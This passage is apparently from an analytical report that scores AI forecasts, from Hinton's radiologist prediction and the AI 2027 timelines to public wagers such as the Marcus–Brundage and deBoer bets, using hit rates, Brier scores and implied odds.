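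Marcus's financial forecasts have been more cautious but carry some of the same risk. He predicted that people would remember 2025 as the peak of the bubble, though he allowed that valuations might rise further before falling. On November 5, 2026, Marcus (2026) announced that the bubble "may finally have popped", and the next day he said markets had lost $2.5 trillion. If the bubble did end then, it probably peaked in 2026, a year later than he predicted. A one-day fall also cannot show that a bubble has burst, and neither prediction specified how far prices had to fall or for how long.

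Even a lasting crash would settle only the financial question. Luu points out that OpenAI and Anthropic could both become worthless while existing models kept changing how people work. The Argument makes the same point with Pets.com, which failed when the dot-com bubble burst, although the internet became at least as important as investors had hoped.

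## Recorded predictions by AI leaders and enthusiasts

People who run AI companies, or expect a great deal of them, usually date their predictions, which makes them easier to score than Ed Zitron's predictions of collapse, which he stopped dating. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs twelve prominent predictions about AI and scores the five that had come due by August 2026 as one hit and four misses.

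### Four missed deadlines

The incorrect predictions came from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and the heads of three AI companies: Elon Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

| Who | Claim | Made | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Deep learning will "do better than radiologists" | 2016 | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | AI helps to read scans, and the US has more radiologists than in 2016 |
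| Musk | AI "smarter than any one human" | April 2024 | About the end of 2025 | AI beats most people at some tasks and fails at others |
| Altman | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Agents have changed programming far more than other office work |
| Amodei | AI writing "90 percent of the code" | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | AI writes most of the code at the leading labs |

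The speakers differed in how sure they sounded. Hinton called his claim "completely obvious". Musk introduced his as "My guess" and added "probably". Amodei said he thought AI would get there in three to six months and might be writing essentially all code within twelve. Altman wrote only that "we may see" such agents in 2025 and that they might materially change what companies produce.

Nobody gave a probability, so a grader has to guess one. If "completely obvious" means 99%, Hinton's Brier score is 0.98. If Musk's "probably" means 60%, his score is 0.36. If Altman's "may" means 30%, his score is 0.09, which is good, although the Ledger counts his forecast as a miss.

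The Ledger's only hit is the 2025 Olympiad gold medal, which the site credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky even though he had given it just a 16% chance.

### What Hinton predicted

Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, because "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". The New Republic also quotes him as adding that it might take ten years. The Ledger uses the five-year date, but both dates have now passed without the prediction coming true.

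Hinton predicted how well AI would read scans, but the Ledger graded him on jobs. Under its rule, he would have been right if the number of radiologists, or the demand for them, had fallen by about 2021. Instead, the number in the US rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The economist Christoph Herpfer puts the growth over the past ten years at about 10%, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and in May 2026, 1,470 openings had been unfilled for more than 60 days.

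The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton had the expertise to predict how well a program could diagnose from images, but his advice to stop training radiologists depended on much outside that expertise. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a study only if a licensed physician does the final read. AI tools have also made scans cheaper and faster, and radiologists' caseloads grew 25% between 2018 and early 2025. A program that read scans better than people could therefore have increased demand for radiologists, so the number of radiologists is a poor test of Hinton's prediction about accuracy.

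The accuracy claim was late too. Gans quotes the writer Deena Mousa's explanation that most radiology models look for one condition in one kind of image. A hospital would need dozens to cover even a modest part of a radiologist's day. That has begun to change. The journal *Science* published a general-purpose medical imaging model from Alibaba in September 2026, according to Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026). Wu (2026) writes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that some systems can now draft a preliminary interpretation or suggest a diagnosis. She adds that doctors cannot safely hand over a task unless they know it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong, which is a reason to keep training them.

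In May 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together.

That is a fair defense of the prediction but not of the advice. A radiology residency often lasts five or six years, so students who ignored his advice in 2016 finished training around his first deadline, when radiologists were in short supply. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

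### Code and agents

Amodei predicted the right direction but too early a date, and the delay was short compared with Hinton's. Its length depends on whether "the code" meant code at Anthropic or across the software industry, which he did not specify. AI could write 90% of Anthropic's code well before it wrote 90% of the industry's.

The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much work it saves. In a randomized trial by METR, open-source developers took longer to finish their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, cites a later METR study that found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low, because developers who valued AI were less willing to take part. In April 2026 Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at about four times. They have reason to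 overestimate it, but a constant bias would not explain the rise from their estimate of 1.25 times seven months earlier.

Altman's claim came closest to being true in programming. Anthropic's coding agent had annualized revenue of over $500 million by September 2025, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. Agents for booking travel or ordering food found few regular users. A judge could have ruled for Altman only by considering software companies rather than offices in general.

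The Ledger doesn't give partial credit. If it had given half credit to Amodei for the direction of his prediction and to Altman for programming, the predictions' overall score would have been 40% instead of 20%.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous site that lists both failed and still-open forecasts, begins with the computer scientists Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who said in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. They were right about the direction, but that is a weak defense if a prediction can be late by any amount. Anyone who had planned around their date would have been badly misled.

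### Musk's deadline and Marcus's offers

In April 2024, Musk predicted AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". On August 31, 2026, he wrote that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of the following year. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, calls this the old prediction with the date quietly moved from 2025 to 2027.

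The newer claim is slightly different because it leaves out physical work but requires AI to be superhuman at every task a person can do on a computer. Still, more than two years passed between the claims and the deadline moved by two years, so Musk's target was almost as far away as before.

Marcus has offered to bet against Musk three times. In 2022 Musk wrote that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and Marcus proposed a $100,000 bet on five tests that he had drawn up with Ernest Davis. To count as AGI, an AI would have to pass at least three:

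- watch a film and explain the characters' conflicts and motives
- read a novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines from a plain-language description
- turn arbitrary published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the stake, and other experts raised the pool to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) write in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* that a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation offered to host the bet alongside an earlier one about machine intelligence. Musk did not reply. The list was fairly favorable to him, since two of the tests concern programming and formal proof, where AI has improved most, and he would have needed only one more to win.

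The day after Musk's 2024 forecast, Marcus published an open letter offering another bet, for $1 million. Marcus reported in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor, Damion Hankejh, had proposed raising it to $10 million. Marcus later listed tasks that AI would have to master. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, he wrote that it might manage some of them by the end of 2025 but doubted that it would manage all. Requiring all of them is far stricter than requiring three out of five, and Musk's phrase could support either test. Musk ignored the 2024 offer and another for $1 million in 2026.

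Musk's silence is weak evidence of what he believes. If he thought his 2024 forecast had a 60% chance of coming true, an even bet of $1 million would have earned him $200,000 on average. That is a trivial sum for one of the world's richest people, and accepting would have drawn attention to his critic. Wadhwa and Marcus admitted that even half a million was "chump change" to him, so the stakes were too small to make him more careful about his forecasts.

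Marcus argues that Musk's errors always favor his share price, and that most technology reporters repeat the forecasts without checking his record. A financial motive alone does not make a forecast wrong, but it is a reason to give a chief executive's predicted date less weight than one from someone with no financial stake.

### Hits, partials and misses

Some enthusiasts grade their own predictions. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. It gives a reason for every verdict and does not edit the original wording of the forecasts.

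A partial is a forecast that was broadly right but failed a specific condition. One example is the forecast that a backlash against data centers in the US would affect the 2026 election results. Opposition to data centers did become a campaign issue, but the forecast failed the condition about election results.

Most of the missed predictions came true after their deadlines. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year, and it had by 2022. In 2023 the report predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, which also happened late. The report counts both as misses because a forecast "that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast".

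The report's forecasts were more accurate about technology companies than about governments and investors. An analysis of the forecasts issued up to 2024, which counted partially correct ones as half, scored them 75% on industry and 63% on research, but 38% each on investment and geopolitics. The investment and geopolitics scores are based on four forecasts each.

The overall success rate depends on how much credit a partial gets, especially for the 2025 forecasts, which produced two hits, five partials and three misses. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for extending exponential trends, similarly gets his famous 86% accuracy rate by including near misses. According to an article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions were correct and 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two.

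| Record | Partials count as misses | Partials count as half | Partials count as hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, all 69 forecasts | 48% | 57% | 67% |
| State of AI Report, 10 forecasts from 2025 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| Kurzweil, 147 predictions, as Diamandis reports them | 78% | 82% | 86% |

Neither record includes probabilities, so a hit rate cannot show skill. The State of AI Report says it prefers to predict unusual events, which would make its 48% hit rate impressive, but someone who bet against every forecast would have been right 33% of the time, or 52% if partly correct forecasts count as misses. The report's Brier score would be 0.43 if each forecast were treated as 90% certain, and 0.25 if each were treated as an even chance.

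### Kurzweil's 86% and Luu's 7%

Kurzweil's accuracy score depends much more on who grades his predictions than on how much credit partly correct ones get. In 2022 Luu graded the Wikipedia list of predictions that Diamandis had cited and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

Luu traces the errors to a habit of "rounding up". In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years, at which point the average person's remaining years would stop shrinking. Luu found that the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the US and 0.3 worldwide. Much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up, which was little evidence of how long people could live. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the predicted date for the milestone from 2011 to 2029.

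Kurzweil made a similar mistake about computer chips. He fitted a curve through several decades of chip data plus one much older point, and concluded that progress was accelerating beyond an exponential. Engineers at the time widely expected the acceleration to be temporary, and Luu recalls hearing this in undergraduate classes. METR and Epoch AI avoid the worst of Kurzweil's mistake by extending measured series and publishing their data, but they still face the question of what is driving the curve.

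Luu is also only one grader, and a harsh one. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. His highest mark, 100%, went to Bryan Caplan, whose method was to make conservative predictions and take the other side of bad bets. Luu warned that his sample of better forecasters was biased because he chose them from memory. But a difference in strictness alone can't make both 86% and 7% reasonable scores for the same record. At least one of the graders must have accepted or rejected predictions for bad reasons, and Luu explains his reasoning in detail.

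Outside graders can reduce this problem by setting their standards first. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast AGI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. Two more are open and two are too early to grade. For each prediction, the scorecard lists in advance the evidence that would reverse its verdict. Even so, the share rated on track is 38% of all eight predictions but 75% of the four with a verdict, and "on track" does not mean that the predicted event has happened.

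The journalist Dylan Matthews, who had warned in 2015 against taking AI risk so seriously, was more generous. According to Velikov, in *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, he judged the essay mostly right. One example was its forecast of $520 billion in AI infrastructure spending for 2026, when actual spending was heading for $650–700 billion. If these figures are accurate, the forecast was too low.

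### Grading *AI 2027*

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might progress to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a similar forecast in 2021. Alexander, the blogger who won the image bet, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the 2021 forecast read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed.

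A scenario is harder to score than a list of predictions, because nobody expects every detail of it to come true. Eli Lifland, a superforecaster and co-author of AI 2027, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group chose the outcomes they thought most likely for the large events and then had to fill in the rest. For example, the scenario gives its AI systems particular goals, which the group had thought perhaps 10% or 20% likely. It would be unfair to count such details as failures, and worse to count only those that happen to come true as successes.

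For each number in the scenario, AI Futures Project estimated the actual pace of change as a percentage of the predicted pace, so 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast.

| Date of grading | What the group measured | Pace compared with *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Averages across categories of prediction | 58–66% |
| February 2026 | The same predictions, each counted separately | 75% (mean), 84% (median) |
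| July 2026 | Preliminary figure with newer data | About 75% |
| August 2026 | Newer predictions only, by several methods | 70–90% |

The two February rows are based on the same evidence. Counting each prediction separately gave a higher score because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. The authors thought computing power was a weaker indicator of the speed of AI progress than other measures, and they used the lower figure, 65%, as their headline result.

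The time-horizon grade depended on which curve the group treated as its prediction. METR's measurements were moving at 104% of the pace of a typical path in the model behind the scenario, but at only 66% of the pace of the curve on the group's graph, which contained an error. The lower figure is the fairer grade for what the group told the public, because readers in 2025 saw the graph.

Other results were mixed. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. The scenario put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the authors estimated the real gap at two months or less. They had correctly expected early agents to be unreliable and slow to find users outside coding. They also gave themselves less credit for easy predictions, noting that one passage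 had already been true when they wrote it.

The worst grade was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software research. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was only 17% of the predicted figure by the group's own estimate. It argued that the 65% headline mainly reflected quantities such as benchmark scores and data center construction, which do not directly measure AI's usefulness. A reply noted that the leading labs' revenue had since passed the scenario's forecast. Uplift fell short partly because the scenario's starting estimate was too high. The group wrote the scenario before METR's trial appeared, and later lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping in early 2025. Uplift could therefore rise during the year and still end near the scenario's starting value.

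The August update dropped the scenario's older predictions, including a SWE-bench Verified score for mid-2025 that had proved much too high. Leaving them out makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but it means the new 70–90% figure no longer scores everything the group predicted. The scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the group acknowledged in the same update that this had apparently not happened. The group also named public attention to AI as its largest error, though it questioned whether it had picked the right survey to measure this.

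The authors should also have expected a pace below 100%, because Alexander had described *AI 2027* at its release as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning he thought about four in five possible futures would be slower.

### Forecasts that moved in both directions

The group's 2027 date for AGI was its mode, the single most likely year, but much of the press took it as the predicted date. The group's medians, the dates by which AGI had an even chance of arriving, were later. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the mode comes well before the median. Several newspapers then compared the old mode with a new median and reported a longer delay than the group had announced.

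AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the median forecasts, some reconstructed from older statements.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

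Lifland made his first large revision after he and the crowd had badly underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU. In 2025 Lifland and Kokotajlo both moved their dates later, partly because of corrections to their model and evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. In April 2026 they began to move them earlier again. AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

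The largest change came on November 10. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI had sped up progress 1.7 times (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7), a level reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if it could have a team of the world's best researchers instead. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

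This was a serious failure for their model, which this time predicted progress that was too slow. Forecasts made less than three months earlier had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's more aggressive settings. Giving 4% to something that happens earns a log score of −3.2 and a Brier score of 0.92, about as bad as Hinton's.

The new date is also uncertain. The group's most important evidence was a single METR report on one company, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The group's simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, while its full model, restricted to futures that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027.

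Forecasters who respond honestly to evidence should revise their dates in both directions, because if they can tell that their next revision will be toward a later date, they should make it now. Kurzweil's date for life expectancy and Musk's for superhuman AI moved only later. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates moved earlier, then later, then earlier again, which looks more like learning, but a median that shifts by several years within months is hard to plan around.

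The condition about slowing down may also make it impossible to score the forecast clearly. If companies or governments delay the work, the group can say that the forecast never applied.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in August 2025 that the powerful AI Amodei had described was on track to be "buildable end of 2026", with many copies running in 2027, according to *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* found that some of the company's statements, such as "we expect", implied a probability above 50%, while others sounded less sure. It predicted that the forecast would clearly have failed by the middle of 2027. Clark's wording makes failure hard to establish, because a company could say at the end of 2026 that such a system was buildable but that it had chosen not to build it.

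## Bets on general ability and on the economy that are still open

At the end of December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years, expected rapid progress. A task counts if AI could do it by the deadline at a modest cost, even if nobody has tried, so the terms cover the case where companies could build a system but don't. They chose ten very different tasks so that only a broadly capable AI could do most of them. Other bettors have avoided narrow tests by using statistics for a whole economy, reasoning that a truly general AI would change them.

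### Eight tasks out of ten

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the tasks. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. If AI can do seven or fewer, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus picks. Brundage's side has an implied probability of

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) = 10/11 ≈ 91%

so it made sense only if he was more than 91% sure. Marcus needed only a 9% chance that AI would fall short. Both men asked readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which reflect Brundage's confidence.

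Each man also promised to donate his full stake whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charity. The odds are still 10 to 1, but losing the choice of charity matters less than losing $20,000. The bet is therefore weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than a cash bet at the same odds would be.

The bettors say that ordinary adults can do four of the tasks, two need an expert, and four would challenge the most capable people alive. The list includes four of the five tests that Marcus offered Elon Musk in 2022. The fifth, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, is missing because the bettors left out physical tasks, which depend on advances in hardware.

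Both men must agree on the judges, who have broad discretion and can take months to decide. The judges may allow up to roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. Developers may adapt a system to a task but may not use ten separate systems. These rules avoid a problem with Barnett's seven milestones, some of which became hard to judge because companies stopped publishing the results. But they make the outcome depend on the opinions of judges the bettors had not yet named.

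Three of the tasks are to write a Pulitzer-caliber book, write an Oscar-caliber screenplay and make a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery. AI can miss only two tasks, so it must do at least one of these. If it were certain to do the other seven and the three were independent, Brundage would break even with a 55% chance on each. If it failed one of the seven, it would have to do two of the three, and the break-even chance would be about 81% on each.

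Few forecasters shared Brundage's confidence. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. At that probability, he would lose $16,260 on average if the stakes were ordinary cash. Metaculus forecasters also gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030. The gap between the two forecasts comes mostly from the bet's higher pass mark and earlier deadline.

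In a passage reproduced in Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Miles Brundage*, Scott Alexander wrote that Brundage had "let Gary off too easily". Marcus's public statements sounded to him like claims that AI is mostly hype, while the bet was about Nobel and Pulitzer prizes. Alexander worried that AI might make a Nobel-quality discovery but not quite write a Pulitzer-quality book, and that Marcus would then claim victory. Marcus would need AI to miss three tasks to win, but Alexander's general complaint is fair. Marcus could win even if AI did seven of the tasks, far more than his critics understand him to have predicted.

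### The tasks in late 2026

In his review of 2025, Marcus wrote that no system had solved "more than 4 (or maybe any)" of the tasks. In September 2026 he put the number at "approximately zero".

| Task | Main evidence or obstacle in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, laugh in the right places and explain the plot | The summary may not contain a single invented detail |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the text | In January 2025, forecasters gave 99% to AI doing this before 2030 |
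| Write brief biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality | Models still make factual errors |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Early in 2026, one forecaster was fairly sure that AI could not play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old without special help |
| Write persuasive legal briefs | One invented case is a failure |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | AI writes most of the code at the leading labs, but people still review and test it |
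| Write a Pulitzer-caliber book | By mid-2026 AI had not produced even a text game as good as an admired existing one |
| Write an Oscar-caliber screenplay | As for the book |
| Make a Nobel-caliber discovery with little or no human help | Major results in mathematics, with disputes over how much people helped |
| Convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Claude and Alpöge's 17.4 million lines of Lean |

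The last task looks closest to done. Daniel Litt, the mathematician who later conceded his own bet, had objected to its wording, and the bettors softened it. An AI now has to correctly convert all 20 of a set of papers from different areas of mathematics into formal mathematics. The papers rely only on theorems that are already in formal libraries or within easy reach of them. An AI that succeeded on 95% of such papers would pass only 36% of the time. The Riemann proof shows that a model can write formal mathematics on an enormous scale, but faithfully converting other people's papers is a different task.

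The discovery task will be harder to judge. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that Alpöge had guided the work for months. The proof also relied on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. On these facts, it fails the condition about human help. OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős conjecture in May fits that condition much better, but the judges would still have to decide whether one disproof is "paradigm-shifting" and whether mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, counts as science here.

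They may also lack the facts they need. When OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results in October, Marcus (2026) pointed out in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the company had not described its procedure or reported how often it failed. He thought the system might be a step toward AGI, or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that would not work outside mathematics.

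Marcus has a good argument that AI has improved fastest where a computer can check the answer. Of the ten tasks, a computer can fully check only proof conversion. It can partly check the software task, because tests catch some bugs but not all. The other eight need a person to judge, for example, whether a joke is funny or a biography is accurate.

His count of zero is probably too low, however, because he counts only what AI "has solved", while the judges will ask what it could do for about $1 million. By that standard, the novel and the proofs are already strong candidates. Going from two or three tasks to eight in about a year would still take a lot of progress, and most of the remaining tasks require near-perfect reliability or prizewinning art.

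Todd drew nearly the opposite conclusion about AI progress in October. He said that AI company leaders were almost the only people who had been too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. He did not score the ten tasks, so he and Marcus may both be right. AI can beat most forecasts on benchmarks and still fail a list of tasks that ranges from understanding a film to making a Nobel-caliber discovery.

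### A Turing test by 2029

The oldest open bet about general ability dates from 2002. Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Ray Kurzweil $10,000 a side that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a computer and with people and tries to tell which one is the computer. The Long Now Foundation hosts the bet, and the loser's money goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

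Kurzweil expected computing power to keep growing exponentially. Different graders have scored his past forecasts anywhere from 7% to 86%. Kapor thought people would be able to tell that a machine without a body or a human life behind it wasn't human. They agreed on a demanding version of the Turing test, in which three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and must also compare well with the people when the judges rank all four by how human they seem.

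In Kapor's bet, a judge can ask about anything for two hours, so the test is more general than an exam. But it measures resemblance to a person, and today's models differ from people partly because they know too much. A system that could explain the proof of any theorem would have to pretend that it couldn't. Companies have little reason to train a model to do that, and someone must also stage the test. The Marcus–Brundage terms excuse a task that has no commercial value, whereas Kapor could win simply because nobody enters a suitable system.

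### Seventeen signs of a normal economy

Freddie deBoer, a writer and former academic, thinks vague terms like "AGI" let AI's promoters change what counts as success, so in February 2026 he offered Alexander a bet on official economic figures. According to his post, as quoted by a reader of Astral Codex Ten, he would stake $5,000 that AI "will not meaningfully disrupt the economy" over three years. He would win only if all 17 of his conditions held on February 14, 2029.

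| Area | Conditions that must all hold |
|---|---|
| Labor | Unemployment at most 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25 to 54 in the labor force; no official occupational category has lost half its jobs |
| Growth | Real GDP between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level; productivity growth of at most 8% in any year and 20% over three |
| Markets and prices | S&P 500 between 60% below and 225% above its starting level; average inflation between −2% and 18% |
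| Companies | Median Fortune 500 profit margin between 2% and 35%; the five largest companies at most 65% of the S&P 500's value |
| Office work | Jobs in professional and business services down by at most 35%; jobs in five named occupations, such as law and software, down by at most 45%; median computing wages down by at most 60%; college graduates still earning at least 30% more than high-school graduates |
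| Inequality | Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality, below 0.60; top 1% with under 35% of income; top 0.1% with under 30% of wealth; median household income down by at most 40% relative to the mean |

The limits are extremely wide. Unemployment of 17% would be a disaster, and deBoer would still win. Yet traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave him only a 61% chance in February. If each of the 17 conditions had a 97% chance of holding, and they were independent, the chance that all of them held would be

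0.97^17 ≈ 0.60

So someone can be nearly certain about each item and still have real doubts about the whole list. Barnett's seven-milestone bet had the opposite problem, since he won only if AI passed at most one milestone.

The conditions are not independent, though. Mass layoffs of office workers would raise unemployment, lower wages and widen inequality together. A boom would likewise raise several growth figures together. Real GDP could hardly rise by 35% in three years without productivity exceeding its 20% limit, unless many more people went to work. When conditions tend to fail together, the chance that all of them hold is higher than the product of their separate chances.

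Traders on Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* priced the conditions separately, giving 86% to the GDP range, 85% each to the five occupations and the income share of the top 1%, 78% to the productivity limit and 71% to the condition that no occupation halves. The chance of all five holding would be 34% if they were independent and at most 71%, the price of the least likely one, if they were perfectly linked. The market's 61% price lies between these figures, which suggests that traders expected any failures to come in clusters. Seventeen independent conditions at 97% each would also give about 60%, but the match is a coincidence, because traders thought several conditions were much less likely than that.

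The weakest condition is also the least connected to deBoer's argument. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes both broad groups of jobs and narrow ones such as interpreters and translators. If deBoer meant the broad groups, the condition is almost safe, because the BLS projected no change larger than 12.4% for any of them between 2024 and 2034. If he meant the narrow ones, any of hundreds of categories could lose him the bet. If 500 categories each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing half their jobs, he would have a 39% chance of losing on this condition.

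Several people noticed the problem. One reader who replied to deBoer suggested counting only categories with at least a million jobs. zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, sided with deBoer on every condition except this one. Under the bet as written, Alexander could win if translators lost their jobs while the rest of the economy carried on as before. He could also lose with GDP up 18% in three years and unemployment at 15%, which few people would call normal.

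### Alexander's answer and some narrower offers

Alexander balked at the offer and proposed ten years instead of three, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). At the market's price, Alexander would have lost $1,100 on average by taking deBoer's bet at even odds, so declining was reasonable even for someone more worried about disruption than most traders. He had also called *AI 2027* a fast scenario. Someone who expects powerful AI around 2030, and some delay before companies reorganize around it, should want a later deadline. But deBoer doubts that the economy will change soon, and a ten-year bet would not test that.

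A commenter on economist Arnold Kling's blog noted that holding shares complicates the incentives. If AI causes a boom, an investor gets rich anyway, so another $5,000 means little. Someone commenting there told deBoer he had a 50% chance of winning, while Kling put it at about 60%.

Other people have bet on a single figure instead of 17 conditions. One of deBoer's readers reported a bet with the AI Futures team that US real GDP would not grow by more than 20% a year on average over any five years ending by 2030. The reader set that limit by multiplying the wartime record of about 13% a year by 1.5. To win, the AI Futures team needs growth far beyond any boom in US history, enough to make the economy about two and a half times as large in five years.

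In a forum discussion, two people bet on US unemployment, which averaged 4% in 2024. One will pay the other $2,000 if the monthly rate averages more than 8% in 2027, and will otherwise collect $1,000. The second bettor therefore has a positive expected return only if the chance of exceeding 8% is above one in three. A serious recession could push unemployment above 8% without reaching deBoer's 18% limit, but it could have causes other than AI.

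### A crash measured by revenue

The same discussion was about a bet on the opposite kind of surprise. Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. (This Marcus is a market trader, not Gary Marcus.) Remmelt wins if at least two of three things happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million
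- Nvidia's data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter

The odds imply a 16.7% chance that Remmelt wins. He first put his chance at about 25%, which would earn him $2,500 on average, while the trader put it at 4%. Remmelt later cut his estimate to 12.5%, which would lose him $1,250 on average, but he kept to the bet.

The terms did not fit Remmelt's own prediction. He expected investors to stop funding companies that lose money, but thought customers might mostly keep paying. He had suggested betting on the amount of venture capital going into AI, or on a low valuation for Anthropic. The trader did not want a rise in interest rates or a new tariff to decide the bet, and Remmelt worried that companies would avoid selling shares at a lower price, as homeowners avoid selling in a slump. They settled on revenue, which is public and easy to check. Remmelt considered it an indirect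 measure but accepted it partly because he was getting high odds.

Remmelt has almost certainly lost. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was earning about $1.7 billion a month, more than the bet's threshold for a full year. Even Ed Zitron's mistaken estimate of Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nine times the threshold for that company, and both companies have grown since. Only the Nvidia condition could still be met, and Remmelt needs more than one condition to win.

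Even so, investors have become more nervous. In October Marcus, the skeptic, reported that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had lost more than half their value in six months. The wider market then fell in November. If this becomes the investment crash that Remmelt feared, he will have been right about the crash but still have paid $5,000. He had seen the bet partly as insurance, since he planned to give any winnings to someone who would organize communities against weakened AI companies.

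### Feast or famine by 2044

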